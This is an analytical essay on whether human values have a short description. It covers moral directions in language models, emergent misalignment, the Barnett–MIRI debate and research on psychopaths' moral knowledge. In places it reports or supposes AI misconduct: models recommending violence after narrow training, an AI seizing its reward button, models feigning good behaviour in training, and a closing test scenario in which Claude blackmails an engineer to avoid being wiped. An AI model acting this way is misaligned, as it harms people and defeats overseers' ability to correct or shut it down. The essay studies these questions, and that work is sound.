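of their variation. For the six moral directions this is 0.38, compared with 0.17 for unrelated ones. Most of the variation lies elsewhere, so the model hasn't reduced the six concerns to a single scale.

Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set one concern against another. In one, a nurse breaks protocol to spare a dying patient hours of agony. On average, only about 12% of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane of its two component concerns, compared with 4% for planes of concerns that the dilemma didn't involve. Reblitz-Richardson takes the other 88% to represent the conflict between the concerns. If so, a model would need separate information about each conflict, which would fit Queloz's argument. But much of the 88% may reflect style, because the dilemmas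 were short narratives and the other sentences were plain statements. When Reblitz-Richardson kept only the part of each direction in the space of the six moral directions, the dilemmas no longer formed a separate group.

The directions also depend on the sentences used to find them, and two reasonable sets of examples can give very different directions for the same concern. In the larger OLMo-2 7B, Reblitz-Richardson found each concern's direction a second time from independently published vignettes. The cosine similarity between the two versions was only 0.07 to 0.21, which is well above chance but means they were nearly perpendicular. Noise probably explains some of the difference, since there were only five vignettes per concern.

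Yu and colleagues showed that such directions can influence what a model answers. They added a multiple of a direction v to the model's activity h:

h′ = h + αv

In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern, answers to a moral questionnaire moved roughly in proportion to α. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break activity into many narrower features, only a few of which are active at once. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, they split care into features for physical suffering, emotional distress and other things. Pushing along the ten features closest to a concern's direction usually changed the answers at least as much as pushing along the direction itself. The same concept can therefore look like one dimension or several, depending on the method.

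Cho and colleagues' experiments suggest that a single direction doesn't contain all of a model's moral knowledge. They reversed Qwen 2.5 7B's activity along its moral direction while the model rated acts. The correlation between its ratings and people's fell from 0.92 to 0.68, whereas a model that relied only on that direction should have begun to praise harmful acts. They reversed the direction at only one layer at a time, though, so later layers may have repaired some of the damage. The same reversal raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and retail prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, which suggests that moral information had been interfering with the price ratings.

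### Emergent misalignment

The most striking evidence for a simple moral scale was found by accident. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained to write insecure code also behaved badly in ways unrelated to code. After this training, GPT-4o recommended violence for making quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. It gave bad answers only 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48. The effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

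One explanation is that the model already has a general notion of a bad or reckless speaker, and that training on one kind of bad behaviour pushes it towards that notion. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before it had any harmful training. The model read the same answers twice, once after being told that the speaker was reckless and once after being told that the same speaker was cautious. The differences in its activity between the two readings gave four directions for each of four subjects, including code and sports. The directions for different subjects overlapped hundreds of times more than expected by chance.

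When Nadaf blocked these directions throughout training on harmful data, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment did not separate general badness from that specific behaviour. It also used a single post-trained model, so it leaves open whether the directions came from pretraining.

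Other studies count against one universal direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) compared directions from models trained on different harmful data. In an Olmo model, the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while the similarity between those for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it behave worse. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also found separate directions for different subjects and no single "evilness" vector.

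These results don't directly contradict Nadaf's, because Nadaf compared descriptions of a reckless and a cautious speaker in one model, while Li and colleagues compared good and bad answers from models after harmful training. A model may have a general notion of recklessness that some training data activates much more than other data does.

Counting how often a model misbehaves can also hide differences in how it misbehaves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, each trained on 13 datasets, for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattering agreement. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed greatly in which kinds they showed. One strong common factor could still explain much of the bad behaviour, but a single number would not show which kinds a model is prone to.

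### A direction for "elephant"

Suppose one direction did control all of a model's good and bad behaviour. One of Zarncke's commenters took such findings as evidence that values are low-dimensional. The essay also cites related evidence from preference training, including a study in which four components reproduced nearly all of the training's effect.

Another commenter replied that a direction for "elephant" would mean nothing to someone who had never heard of elephants. Likewise, a direction for goodness shows where a thought falls on a scale the model already has, but it doesn't describe what makes things good.

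Any direction in one layer of OLMo-2 1B, which Reblitz-Richardson probed, consists of 2,048 numbers, or about 4 kilobytes at 16 bits each. The direction for grammatical tense takes up as much space as the one for care, so the size of a direction can't measure how complicated the concept is.

The number of dimensions also doesn't measure how much information a moral scale contains. Height above sea level is one-dimensional, since every place on Earth has a single height, but an accurate map of those heights takes up a very large file. Likewise, a moral scale could give each act a single number using a rule of any length. The first commenter partly conceded this, saying that the model's conception of goodness is presumably in the weights that the direction activates.

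The commenter still expected fewer than about ten components to explain most of the variation in how people rank actions. That may well be true, and it would make the judgments easier to summarise. But it wouldn't limit K(v), because each component could have a long description and the remaining variation could include rare cases that people care about a lot.

Directions give evidence about K(v|w), the number of bits needed to specify values v to a system that already has a body of knowledge w. Reblitz-Richardson trained each probe on 64 sentences, half moral and half neutral. Given the model and the sentences, specifying a probe takes at most 64 bits of labels plus a short training program. Nadaf obtained directions for recklessness by contrasting 12 pairs of descriptions of a speaker. The 6,000 examples of insecure code probably also selected a kind of behaviour that the model could already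 represent, more than they taught it what bad behaviour is. This suggests that K(v|w) is small for broad moral concepts when w is a trained model. But because of entanglement, a short description may pick out a scale that mixes kinds of good that people distinguish.

Takemoto's result is hard to assign to either quantity, because its target is so small and much of the distance may come from how models choose rather than from what they know. Only the size of the model file bears directly on K(v), and it gives only an upper bound on the complexity of an approximation to v. That bound will fall if developers get the same accuracy from smaller models, but we can't tell from it whether human values need 50 billion bits or 5,000.

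## Does this success refute the claim that human values are complex?

A model's file size can't settle whether human values have a long description. But the claim that they do was also one of theorists' reasons for expecting AI to be hard to align. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had weakened this reason. The essay challenged Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. All three replied, and the dispute continued into 2024.

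### Barnett's argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. MIRI's writers treated two problems as hard: specifying human values, and making an AI care about them.
2. To solve the first problem, developers need a function they can consult, which takes a description of an outcome and returns how good it is.
3. The function only has to be about as accurate as an ordinary person's judgment.
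4. People can ask GPT-4 how good an outcome is, and its answers are nearly as good as an ordinary person's.
5. So the first problem is easier than MIRI's writers suggested.

Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he agrees that making an AI care may be the harder problem. He also doesn't accuse MIRI of predicting that AI would fail to understand people. An AI that understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, so its understanding doesn't automatically give people a function they can consult.

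He has good evidence for the first premise. Soares wrote in 2016 that it would not be easy to extract people's preferences safely from a model of a human. In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. An entry on Arbital, the site that hosted much of Yudkowsky's reference writing, says a nice AI is difficult to build because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify".

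A commenter who had worked on MIRI's write-ups of the cauldron example said it was meant to expose a gap in theory, namely that nobody could write down a simple formal description of a system that would fill a cauldron without serious side effects. This is at least partly a claim about specification, so it supports Barnett's first premise more than it undermines it.

For the third premise, Barnett cites *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which is about the judgments a particular person would make. He also cites *AGI Ruin*, in which Yudkowsky asks for much less than an AI with exactly human values. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that carried out a crucial engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But Barnett also describes a solution as a function that an AI could safely optimise. A function can match ordinary people's judgments and still be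 unsafe to optimise, because ordinary people can be wrong about unfamiliar cases. Barnett shifts between requiring a match with ordinary judgments and requiring a function that is safe to optimise, and several of his critics accept that GPT-4 meets the first standard but not the second.

The fourth premise holds for short descriptions of plainly good or bad acts, but it is less certain for conflicts between values and for opinion outside the West. In addition, the accuracy studies covered single acts, whereas a function that rated any outcome would have to handle descriptions of whole futures.

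### A hundred lines of Python

Linch, a commenter whose summary Barnett largely accepted, put the argument in terms of program length. If someone had told you in 2000 that 100 lines of Python code could specify human values perfectly, you should have concluded that human values weren't very complex. Anyone who then learned how to make an AI optimise for a chosen program could build an AI with human values. Linch suggested that a looser version of such a program existed by 2023. It takes up part of GPT-4's connection strengths instead of 100 lines, and it specifies human values only as well as a person at the 85th percentile could.

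The original 100 lines would have come close to refuting Yudkowsky's thesis. Yudkowsky claims that one page of Python is too short to encode Frankena's list of human goods, and 100 lines make about two pages, or 32,000 bits at 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character. That no longer holds after the first relaxation, because even the 8-billion-parameter model described earlier takes up 64 billion bits, two million times as much. Linch rightly points out that the part concerned with values must be much smaller than the whole model, because GPT-4 knows so much else, but nobody has extracted this part and measured it.

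Barnett later wrote that this comparison conveyed his main point better than the idea that human values are much simpler than Yudkowsky had portrayed. His point was that developers now have an explicit representation of human values that takes little compute to run, and they can use it to give an AI accurate feedback during training. In the notation used earlier, his claim is about the conditional length K(v|w), not the length from scratch, K(v). He thinks the complexity thesis shows little more than that an AI has to learn human values, because nobody can program them by hand.

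### What has to go into an AI's preferences

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. His argument was about what an AI's preferences would have to contain. He held that putting anything in particular into those preferences is already difficult, and that the complexity of human values makes it harder and more dangerous than putting in a single bit of information. In the discussion under Barnett's essay, he compared progress in prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well need good bearings, but better ones are no reason to expect anyone to build it.

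In a 2024 comment, Yudkowsky suggested that people might need to get a few tens of thousands of bits into an AI's preferences, and he used 13,333 as an example. For his purposes, anything between a hundred bits and a billion would be about the same problem. He added that the wish story implies only that the bits have to get into the preferences somehow, and an AI can know all of them without wanting any of what they describe. The story doesn't imply that supplying the bits is laborious, since people could perhaps type in 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

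These numbers are hard to interpret as the length of a description from scratch. At 8 bits a character, 13,333 bits is about 1,700 characters of code, which would fit on the single page of Python that Yudkowsky considers too short. A program that started from nothing would also have to define a human body before it could mention burns. His estimate makes more sense as a conditional description length, meaning the length of a description for a system that already has concepts such as mothers and fires. On that reading, language models do bear on the thesis, because Strimling and colleagues got fair estimates of everyday American norms from a trained model with a prompt of roughly 8,000 bits. Yudkowsky could still object that a prompt selects what a model predicts, and that nobody knows how to write one that reliably selects a superintelligence's goals.

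Barnett asked why anyone would bring up the complexity of human values if it had nothing to do with how hard it is to make an AI care about them. If it does matter, he argued, a function that rates outcomes should help. Developers would only have to make the AI care about the function's output, which they could specify simply by pointing to the function.

Yudkowsky answered that a perfect function of this kind might simplify some approaches, but that it has to exist as something physical and nobody can connect it directly to an AI's preferences. If it is a person pressing a button, an AI that investigates what controls the button will discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett is more optimistic about supervision. He thinks evaluating an answer is usually easier than producing one, and that supervisors can use software less autonomous than the AI to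 help evaluate and monitor it.

The button would be a serious problem even if human values were simple. An AI could just as easily seize a button that stood for the number of diamonds in the world, which is a much simpler goal than human values.

Another exchange from 2024 makes the role of complexity clearer. One commenter reconstructed MIRI's case roughly as a lottery. Training gives an AI some goal or other, nobody knows how to steer training towards a particular goal, and complicated goals come up less often than simple ones. An AI is therefore unlikely to end up with human values. Another commenter replied that the conclusion would follow even if human values were much simpler. If a goal takes N bits to specify, a blind draw produces it with a probability of about

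P = 2^−N

For N = 100, this probability is already less than one in 10^30. A blind draw would almost certainly miss human values whether they take a hundred bits to specify or a billion, which may be why Yudkowsky treats the whole range as one problem.

Complexity makes a practical difference only if developers can control some of the bits. If they could reliably set 500, they could give an AI a 100-bit goal but not a 13,333-bit one, unless they could use the 500 bits to point to something the AI already represents. Barnett thinks language models make this much easier. Yudkowsky thinks the pointing is the unsolved part, and that better prediction has barely helped with it.

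### Telephoning a stranger

According to one commenter's summary of Barnett's side, a very short program can now point to human values because it only has to call GPT and ask what is good. Bensinger replied that a program that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers can also be short. Since telephones don't solve any major part of the alignment problem, he asked how anyone would use GPT-4 to solve one.

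This is a good reply to an argument based only on the program's shortness. Both programs are short because they leave the judgment to something outside them. But other commenters thought the stranger was a poor comparison. A person on the telephone doesn't know the context of the AI's decision, couldn't take all of it in, and is slower and less capable than the AI asking for advice. A language model built into the AI would share the AI's knowledge and could follow its reasoning as it happened. One commenter compared this to consulting someone as clever as you who is plugged directly into your brain.

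Language models can also supply verdicts faster. At one minute a call, a single caller would need about 19 years without a break to collect ten million verdicts, whereas many copies of a model can work at once. Another commenter, Writer, argued that a language model could therefore train an AI for much longer and in much more detail than human advisers could. This gives Bensinger a concrete use for the answers but doesn't make them more accurate, and an AI trained on millions of verdicts may learn to exploit the mistakes they share. Consulting several models would help only partly, because models from different companies make some of the same errors about social norms.

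In an older essay, Bensinger considered telling an early AI to adopt friendly values as soon as it was clever enough to understand them. He objected that someone would have to write this instruction in code, and that there would be no "ghost in the machine" to know what the words meant. Yudkowsky had a similar worry. He thought a formula for working out human values from evidence might be much shorter than the values themselves, but according to Arbital, critics had quickly rejected every formal proposal for one as of 2017. Today's language models interpret ordinary English instructions well enough to remove Bensinger's obstacle, at least in familiar cases. A developer still has to make the system act on the instruction and make sure that the system interprets it correctly in unfamiliar cases.

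### What is worth optimising for

Soares accepts that GPT-4 can work out what to do when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He says the hard part of specifying values is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", and good answers to everyday dilemmas don't reveal what those concepts are. He doesn't think ordinary people can single them out directly either. With much more time and greater abilities, people might create a wonderful future, but the verdicts they can give today contain little of what would go into it.

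Barnett asked Soares to name something people can do that models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares instead predicted the result of a hypothetical test. Developers would train a model only on data from before 1990, or remove everything from the community that discusses these problems, and then ask the model what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further.

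This would test whether a model can realise that goodness is hard to describe directly and then invent an indirect way to specify it. It would be a poor test of how well the model knows human values, because nearly everyone alive in 1990 would have failed it. Soares considers it only tangentially relevant. Researchers could test his main claim more directly by collecting plans that people approve of at first but reject after studying them for a week. If a model predicts the first verdicts well but not the later ones, it lacks something that matters for optimisation.

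Soares also concedes a good deal to Barnett. He thinks specifying values wouldn't be especially hard if an AI could take its goal indirectly, from what careful people would conclude. He also thinks choosing what to optimise for is less than a fifth of the alignment problem, and that most of the rest is getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal at all. But he wouldn't use a language model in place of the careful people, because he argues that small flaws in its model of how humans reflect could lead to very different final goals.

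### Easier to point to than what?

Another commenter agreed that what matters is a goal's complexity relative to the model's knowledge, but denied that a low figure is good news by itself. A better model of the world makes everything in it easier to point to, including goals that nobody wants an AI to have. If training favours simple goals, and both human values v and a rival goal u fit the training data, then the odds between them are roughly

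P(v) / P(u) = 2^(K(u|w) − K(v|w))

Suppose that better knowledge reduces K(v|w) from 1,030 bits to 30, and K(u|w) from 1,020 bits to 20. Human values are now far easier to specify, but the odds still favour the rival by about 1,000 to 1.

The rival goal could be as mundane as getting people's approval. The commenter was more worried about an AI that behaves well in training because it expects to pursue some other long-term goal later. Many goals would give an AI this incentive, so training could be much more likely to produce one of them than to produce human values. The commenter also saw one reason for hope in language models, which is that pure prediction may be a relatively simple goal, so training is fairly likely to produce it.

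This objection is stronger than one based on the size of K(v), because it would hold even if a single sentence could specify human values. It is also harder to test, because nobody can calculate K in general and real training may not work like a random draw that favors simpler goals. Developers can also choose training examples that rule out some of the rivals. The studies of moral directions inside models show that a model can represent right and wrong, but not which goals training would make it pursue, so they don't settle whether the objection is correct.

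A commenter on MIRI's side gave a different reason why preferences might be harder to get right than beliefs. The commenter argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, since an AI that reasons badly about human psychology will probably reason badly about biochemistry too, but an AI can care nothing for human welfare and still be excellent at astrophysics. The commenter 1a3orn answered that developers can correct bad behaviour through training. If half of the training examples reward good behaviour, then training penalises a tendency to behave badly as much as it penalises a false belief. The MIRI-side commenter replied that an AI with an unrelated goal would escape this penalty if it believed that good behaviour would serve that goal.

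### Stated values or idealised values

Part of the dispute comes from different meanings of "human values". One commenter concluded that Barnett and most of the others meant stated values, which anyone can find out by asking GPT-4 or a random person. MIRI meant idealised values, the result of a long process of reflection. To work those out, an AI might need to come up with new moral concepts and arguments. The commenter thought this would be about as hard as making scientific discoveries, and far beyond GPT-4.

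Yudkowsky's writings support both readings. His story about the burning building depends on ordinary preferences, which an AI with an average person's judgment would understand. But in 2008 he wrote that no set of labelled examples could fully mark the boundaries of "good". The future will contain borderline cases that nobody has imagined, and people would have to argue about them to find out what they think.

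Barnett replies that Yudkowsky advised people to begin with an AI that carries out limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, rather than with idealised values. Arbital suggests that describing such a task safely might be simpler than describing everything that matters, though this might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Barnett considers GPT-4 substantial progress on the smaller problem, because it usually does what people mean rather than what they literally ask for. This is a fair answer to the claim that MIRI cared only about idealised values, but it doesn't show that a model knows those values.

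*Don't use the phrase "human values"* recommends that writers state which preferences they mean and whether they think it is morally good to pursue them. One reply defends the phrase's ambiguity because newcomers to AI alignment tend to start arguing at once about which principles an AI should follow. The ambiguity may help to postpone that argument, but it worsened the debate about whether GPT-4's success refutes the complexity claim. GPT-4's answers are good evidence about stated values and very weak evidence about idealised ones, so each side could reasonably think that the other had missed the point.

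### Fragility under optimisation

Barnett left the fragility of value out of his argument. He accepted that an AI with every human value except an objection to murder could be catastrophic. He also accepted that a specification as good as human judgment might have strange flaws that show up only under extreme optimisation.

The harm from such flaws depends on what kind of errors they are, as well as on how large they are on average. Suppose an AI chooses the plan with the highest rating R, where R is the plan's true value V plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves. If we measure value from that of an average plan, then on average

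value of the chosen plan = ρ × value of the best plan

where ρ is the correlation between R and V. If ρ is 0.95, the AI gets 95% of the available value, however many plans it considers. This is close to what Katja Grace expects when she suggests that learned values would have mild flaws.

Suppose instead that one plan in a million is worthless but has some feature that gives it the highest possible rating. Such plans are too rare to affect the correlation much. An AI that considers 100 plans has a 0.01% chance of coming across one, but an AI that considers ten million will almost certainly come across at least one and choose it. A test with a few hundred random plans couldn't distinguish this rating function from the harmless one.

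Soares recalled an example from Yudkowsky in which an AI looks for such a plan deliberately. To learn whether its goal is what people value or whatever they give a thumbs-up, the AI can construct something that looks good to people but isn't, and see how they rate it. The example shows how a gap between approval and value could matter, but not how often learned values would contain such gaps, or whether the AI's choice would be worthless or only somewhat disappointing. To find out, researchers would have to let a system search hard for outcomes that a model rates highly, then have people carefully examine the highest-rated ones.

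Grace argues that if AI gains influence gradually, the outcome depends on how quickly people can correct its values compared with how quickly it gains power. She notes that many agents, including corporations and some individuals, already have goals that conflict with broad human values, and that law and social pressure restrain them imperfectly. She finds this alarming, but doesn't think slightly misaligned AI would obviously be worse. Her argument is not very reassuring if an AI can prevent people from correcting it.

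The critics also disagreed about whether human-level judgment is good enough. Barnett asked whether MIRI believed that a very moral and intelligent person who became godlike would destroy the world. Vaniver, another commenter, answered "probably yes", arguing that a good neighbour isn't necessarily a good judge or general, and that people have had little reason to work out how someone with unlimited power should behave. Barnett pointed out that Yudkowsky would prefer to enhance human intelligence before building a godlike AI, although enhanced humans wouldn't start with superhuman moral judgment either. Vaniver understood Yudkowsky to think that enhancement is risky but the least bad option.

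Bensinger would aim for something narrower than human values. He would bet that making a superintelligence corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown, takes far fewer bits than making it behave like a trustworthy human. Giving it humanity's idealised values would take many more bits still. He would be satisfied with an AI that built the technology to scan and emulate human brains and then shut itself down. He thinks even corrigibility would take a very large number of bits, and that training an AI to be highly competent works against corrigibility. Noosphere89, another commenter, expects corrigibility to be fairly easy and thinks it would remove most of the need to give AI human values. If developers can aim for corrigibility, the difficulty of alignment doesn't depend directly on K(v), because most of what people value doesn't have to be in the AI's preferences.

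### Which version of the thesis the evidence damages

A year after his essay, Barnett wrote that he had been careless with his wording but hadn't changed his mind. Yudkowsky hadn't changed his mind either, and wrote in 2024 that people who think language models show that alignment is "hugely easy" are mistaken.

Barnett proposed two observations that might count against Yudkowsky's larger theory. One is a model that matches the top 1% of people on long computer-based tasks, follows instructions as people intend, and lets them shut it down or modify it. The other is an economy in which humanity has survived, AI does much of the scientific research, and AI has helped develop nanotechnology that can copy a strawberry cell by cell. Either would be evidence about how easily people can control AI, but wouldn't show that human values have a short description, because an AI can follow instructions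 without containing a complete account of what people value.

Yudkowsky did concede that MIRI hadn't expected GPT-4. That matters because of what one reply to him calls an old paradox: an AI has to understand human values before it can care about them, but people expected any AI capable of understanding them to be lethal if it didn't already care. Models learned to predict ordinary moral judgments long before they were that dangerous. Developers can therefore use this knowledge in training and correct at least some of their mistakes, which MIRI's older arguments gave them little reason to expect.

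The evidence counts most strongly against the idea that people would have to spell out their values in detail before any machine short of a superintelligence could tell good outcomes from bad ones. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger deny ever thinking that AI would be unable to understand human values. But their examples, in which wishes are granted and brooms follow orders literally, suggested that someone would have to supply the missing details, and for everyday cases a few words of English are now usually enough.

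The formal thesis holds up much better. Yudkowsky defined it for an AI that gets no further data from people once its builders finish it. A trained language model that nobody updates meets this condition, and it contains billions of bits. One would therefore expect it to succeed if human values were complex, but also if they were simple and most of those bits were about other things.

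## What follows from the difference between predicting values and holding them?

In their dispute with Barnett, MIRI's writers distinguished an AI's knowledge of human values from its preferences. The same distinction limits what a language model's accuracy can show about human values. To predict that people will condemn a man for reading his sister's diary aloud at dinner, a system needs information about people, but it doesn't need to care what happens to the sister. Its success shows that a learner can pick up value concepts from text, but not that anyone could come to hold values, and be moved to act by them, in the same way.

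This objection doesn't depend on whether language models have values of their own. A wine merchant who loves wine and a teetotaller who has read ten thousand reviews might forecast critics' scores equally well, and you couldn't tell from the forecasts which of them wants to drink wine.

### Knowing a standard without adopting it

People's understanding of evolution is a familiar example of the gap. According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours a gene for helping a relative when

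r · b > c

where c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the relative, both counted in offspring, and r is how closely the two are related (one half for full siblings, one eighth for first cousins). The rule favours giving up one child so that a brother can have three more (3/2 > 1), but not so that a cousin can (3/8 < 1). A biology student can apply it without a single mistake and feel no pull to live by it. An adopted child who is no relation has an r of zero, so the rule never favours the cost of raising one, and biologists adopt children anyway.

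Here, "favours" describes which genes spread, not an attitude. The example therefore shows that a person can master a standard for ranking actions without acquiring a motive to follow it. Moral standards might be different, and some philosophers think they are.

### The amoralist

In moral philosophy, an amoralist is someone who knows that certain acts are wrong but has no inclination to avoid them. A weak-willed thief feels bad about stealing, while an amoralist agrees that stealing is wrong but considers this irrelevant to his plans.

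Philosophers disagree about whether such a person is possible. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who really judges an act wrong must have some motivation not to do it, or must have it if he is rational. Externalists, such as David Brink, reply that the amoralist is conceivable, and that the motivation comes from something other than the judgment, such as sympathy or a wish to be decent. R. M. Hare, an internalist, answered that the amoralist uses moral words in inverted commas. When he calls theft "wrong", he means that it is the sort of thing other people call wrong. Michael Smith, one of the philosophers behind the argument from patterns, compared the amoralist to someone blind from birth who has learned a reliable way of applying colour words. She would agree with sighted people about which tomatoes are red, but people could still dispute whether she fully understood the word.

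The dispute makes little difference to the description length of stated values. Hare's amoralist may make no moral judgments, but he has all the information needed to reproduce other people's, so if v is a record of their verdicts, he knows v in full. The dispute matters more for idealised values, because there is no usage to copy on questions people haven't yet thought through. Someone who cares about fairness can ask what it requires in a new case, while Hare's amoralist can only try to predict what people would eventually say.

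### What psychopathic offenders know

Psychopathy is the closest thing to a real test of the amoralist. Its traits include superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. Zhang (2023), in *An Analysis of the Moral Judgement Ability of Psychopaths*, uses experiments on psychopathic people to examine whether they have moral concepts and make genuine moral judgments.

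*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared 35 healthy men with 37 offenders from a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre, 14 of them psychopathic. Clinicians had scored the offenders on a standard checklist of psychopathic traits. In a separate stress test, the hormone cortisol rose significantly in the healthy men and the other offenders but not in the psychopathic offenders, which fits the idea that psychopathic people have flatter emotional responses.

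The men read 21 dilemmas in which harming someone would bring a benefit, usually saving more lives. In seven, the harm was impersonal, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. In the other 14, it was personal, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. After each dilemma, the men answered yes or no to a question of the form "Would you X?" All three groups said yes more often to impersonal harm than to personal, and the groups did not differ significantly on either kind. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people understand the difference between right and wrong but don't care about it.

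The sample is too small to support a conclusion that firm. With groups of 14 and 35, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about

2.8 · √(1/14 + 1/35) ≈ 0.9

standard deviations, which is large. On four of the 11 dilemmas in which the harm would benefit other people, the psychopathic offenders said yes more often by 20 to 40 percentage points. That could be chance, but it could also be a real difference that the study was unable to confirm.

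The wording is also awkward, because "Would you push him?" is about what a man would do, while the conclusion is about what he knows. To check whether the offenders were lying, the researchers also gave them a questionnaire on matters such as how important it is to keep a promise to a friend. The groups' scores were again similar, but this is a weak check because those questions would be the easiest for a liar to fake. The evidence for "don't care" comes mainly from the psychopathic offenders' crimes and flat emotional responses. But the non-psychopathic offenders had also committed murders and sexual offences, and they judged the dilemmas much as the healthy men did. So a man's crimes alone don't show whether he didn't care or cared too little to stop himself.

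In earlier research, by contrast, the psychologist James Blair had found that psychopathic adults tend not to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. They tend to treat hitting a waiter and wearing pyjamas to a restaurant as equally forbidden. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave a new version of this task to 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy. Prisoners who want to seem reformed might call everything seriously wrong, so the researchers had them sort the acts into two categories and told them that half belonged in each. Total psychopathy scores did not predict performance, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

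The philosophical paper *Psychopaths and blame* disputes how much this success proves. Telling prisoners that exactly half the acts belong in each category helps them a good deal. The paper reports that intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in the prisoners' answers, and suggests that clever people can work out how others use moral words. Prisoners who scored higher on the emotional component of psychopathy did worse, as one would expect if they had to rely on their own reactions when such cues ran out. If this is right, some of the prisoners passed much as a language model would, by learning patterns in what other people say. That would be a problem for a court that wants to know whether a man understands the wrong he did, but it doesn't weaken the claim that the patterns are there to be learned.

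*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual choices in dilemmas like the trolley cases and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning, so it accounted for under 3% of the variation in either. For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.16 corresponds to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. A study the size of Cima's would detect a difference that small roughly one time in six, so its null result is compatible with the pooled result. Even the 0.16 overstates any ignorance of right and wrong, because "unusual" here means being readier to sacrifice one person to save several, and someone can make that choice while knowing that killing is wrong.

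Other studies separate knowledge from motivation more directly. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment in which some American participants said whether they personally found an action acceptable, while others predicted whether society would. If psychopathic people differed from others only in what they know, psychopathy should be related equally to both kinds of answer. The results suggested that differences in both knowledge and personal standards play a part. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites two studies in which people with stronger psychopathic traits were more willing to choose the harmful action that saves more lives, but no more likely to judge it right.

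However, knowledge and feeling may not be fully separable. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathy did affect judgments about causing other people emotional distress, and argues that standard dilemmas miss this because they test abstract principles. Someone who isn't disturbed by another person's fear may learn less about which acts are cruel. On the whole, the human evidence still fits the objection well. Psychopathy is partly defined by not caring, yet knowledge of what people condemn varies only slightly with it.

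### Content and link

Holding a value takes information about what the value covers, and something that connects this content to action. If v is the content, ℓ is the link and w is what the system already knows, the chain rule from earlier gives

K(v, ℓ | w) ≈ K(v | w) + K(ℓ | v, w)

up to a small error. Judgment prediction provides evidence about K(v|w). Even perfect accuracy would leave K(ℓ|v,w) open, because a system can fill in questionnaires without using its knowledge of v for anything else.

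An optimist can reply that once a machine has the content of human values, the link from that content to its actions should take little to specify. If the machine already draws up plans and predicts their results, the instruction "carry out the plan whose result v ranks highest" is one sentence, and perhaps a line or two of code. Similarly, a kind man, an amoralist and a sadist could all know exactly which acts are cruel, and it takes under two bits (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6) to specify whether a person avoids such acts, is indifferent to them or seeks them out.

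A realistic link has to contain more than that, because values compete with other motives. For instance, it has to specify how much honesty counts against finishing a job on time. But giving each of 30 values and 20 other motives an 8-bit strength adds only 400 bits, or about 50 characters of text. The link gets long only if these strengths depend on circumstances in complicated ways, as people's may when they are frightened or in love.

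The optimist is probably right that the link can have a short description, but that may be of little use to a developer. The imaginary machine has a separate place for the rule that ranks results, so someone can write v into it. A language model's connection strengths mix its knowledge with its tendencies to act, and nobody knows how to write the one-line link into them. Developers have to instil the link by training, and a short rule can still be hard to learn, as the rule about odd numbers of digits was for a learner looking in the wrong place. The practical question is therefore how far training on some situations carries over to others.

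### Training the link

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a failure in which the model very likely had the relevant knowledge. In one fictional scenario, Anthropic's model Claude works through a company's emails and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Models that chose to blackmail Kyle often wrote that this was "an ethical gray area", then went ahead because being wiped would stop them from pursuing their assigned goal. Most people would call the blackmail plainly wrong, and a model that can rate everyday scenarios accurately should have been able to predict that.

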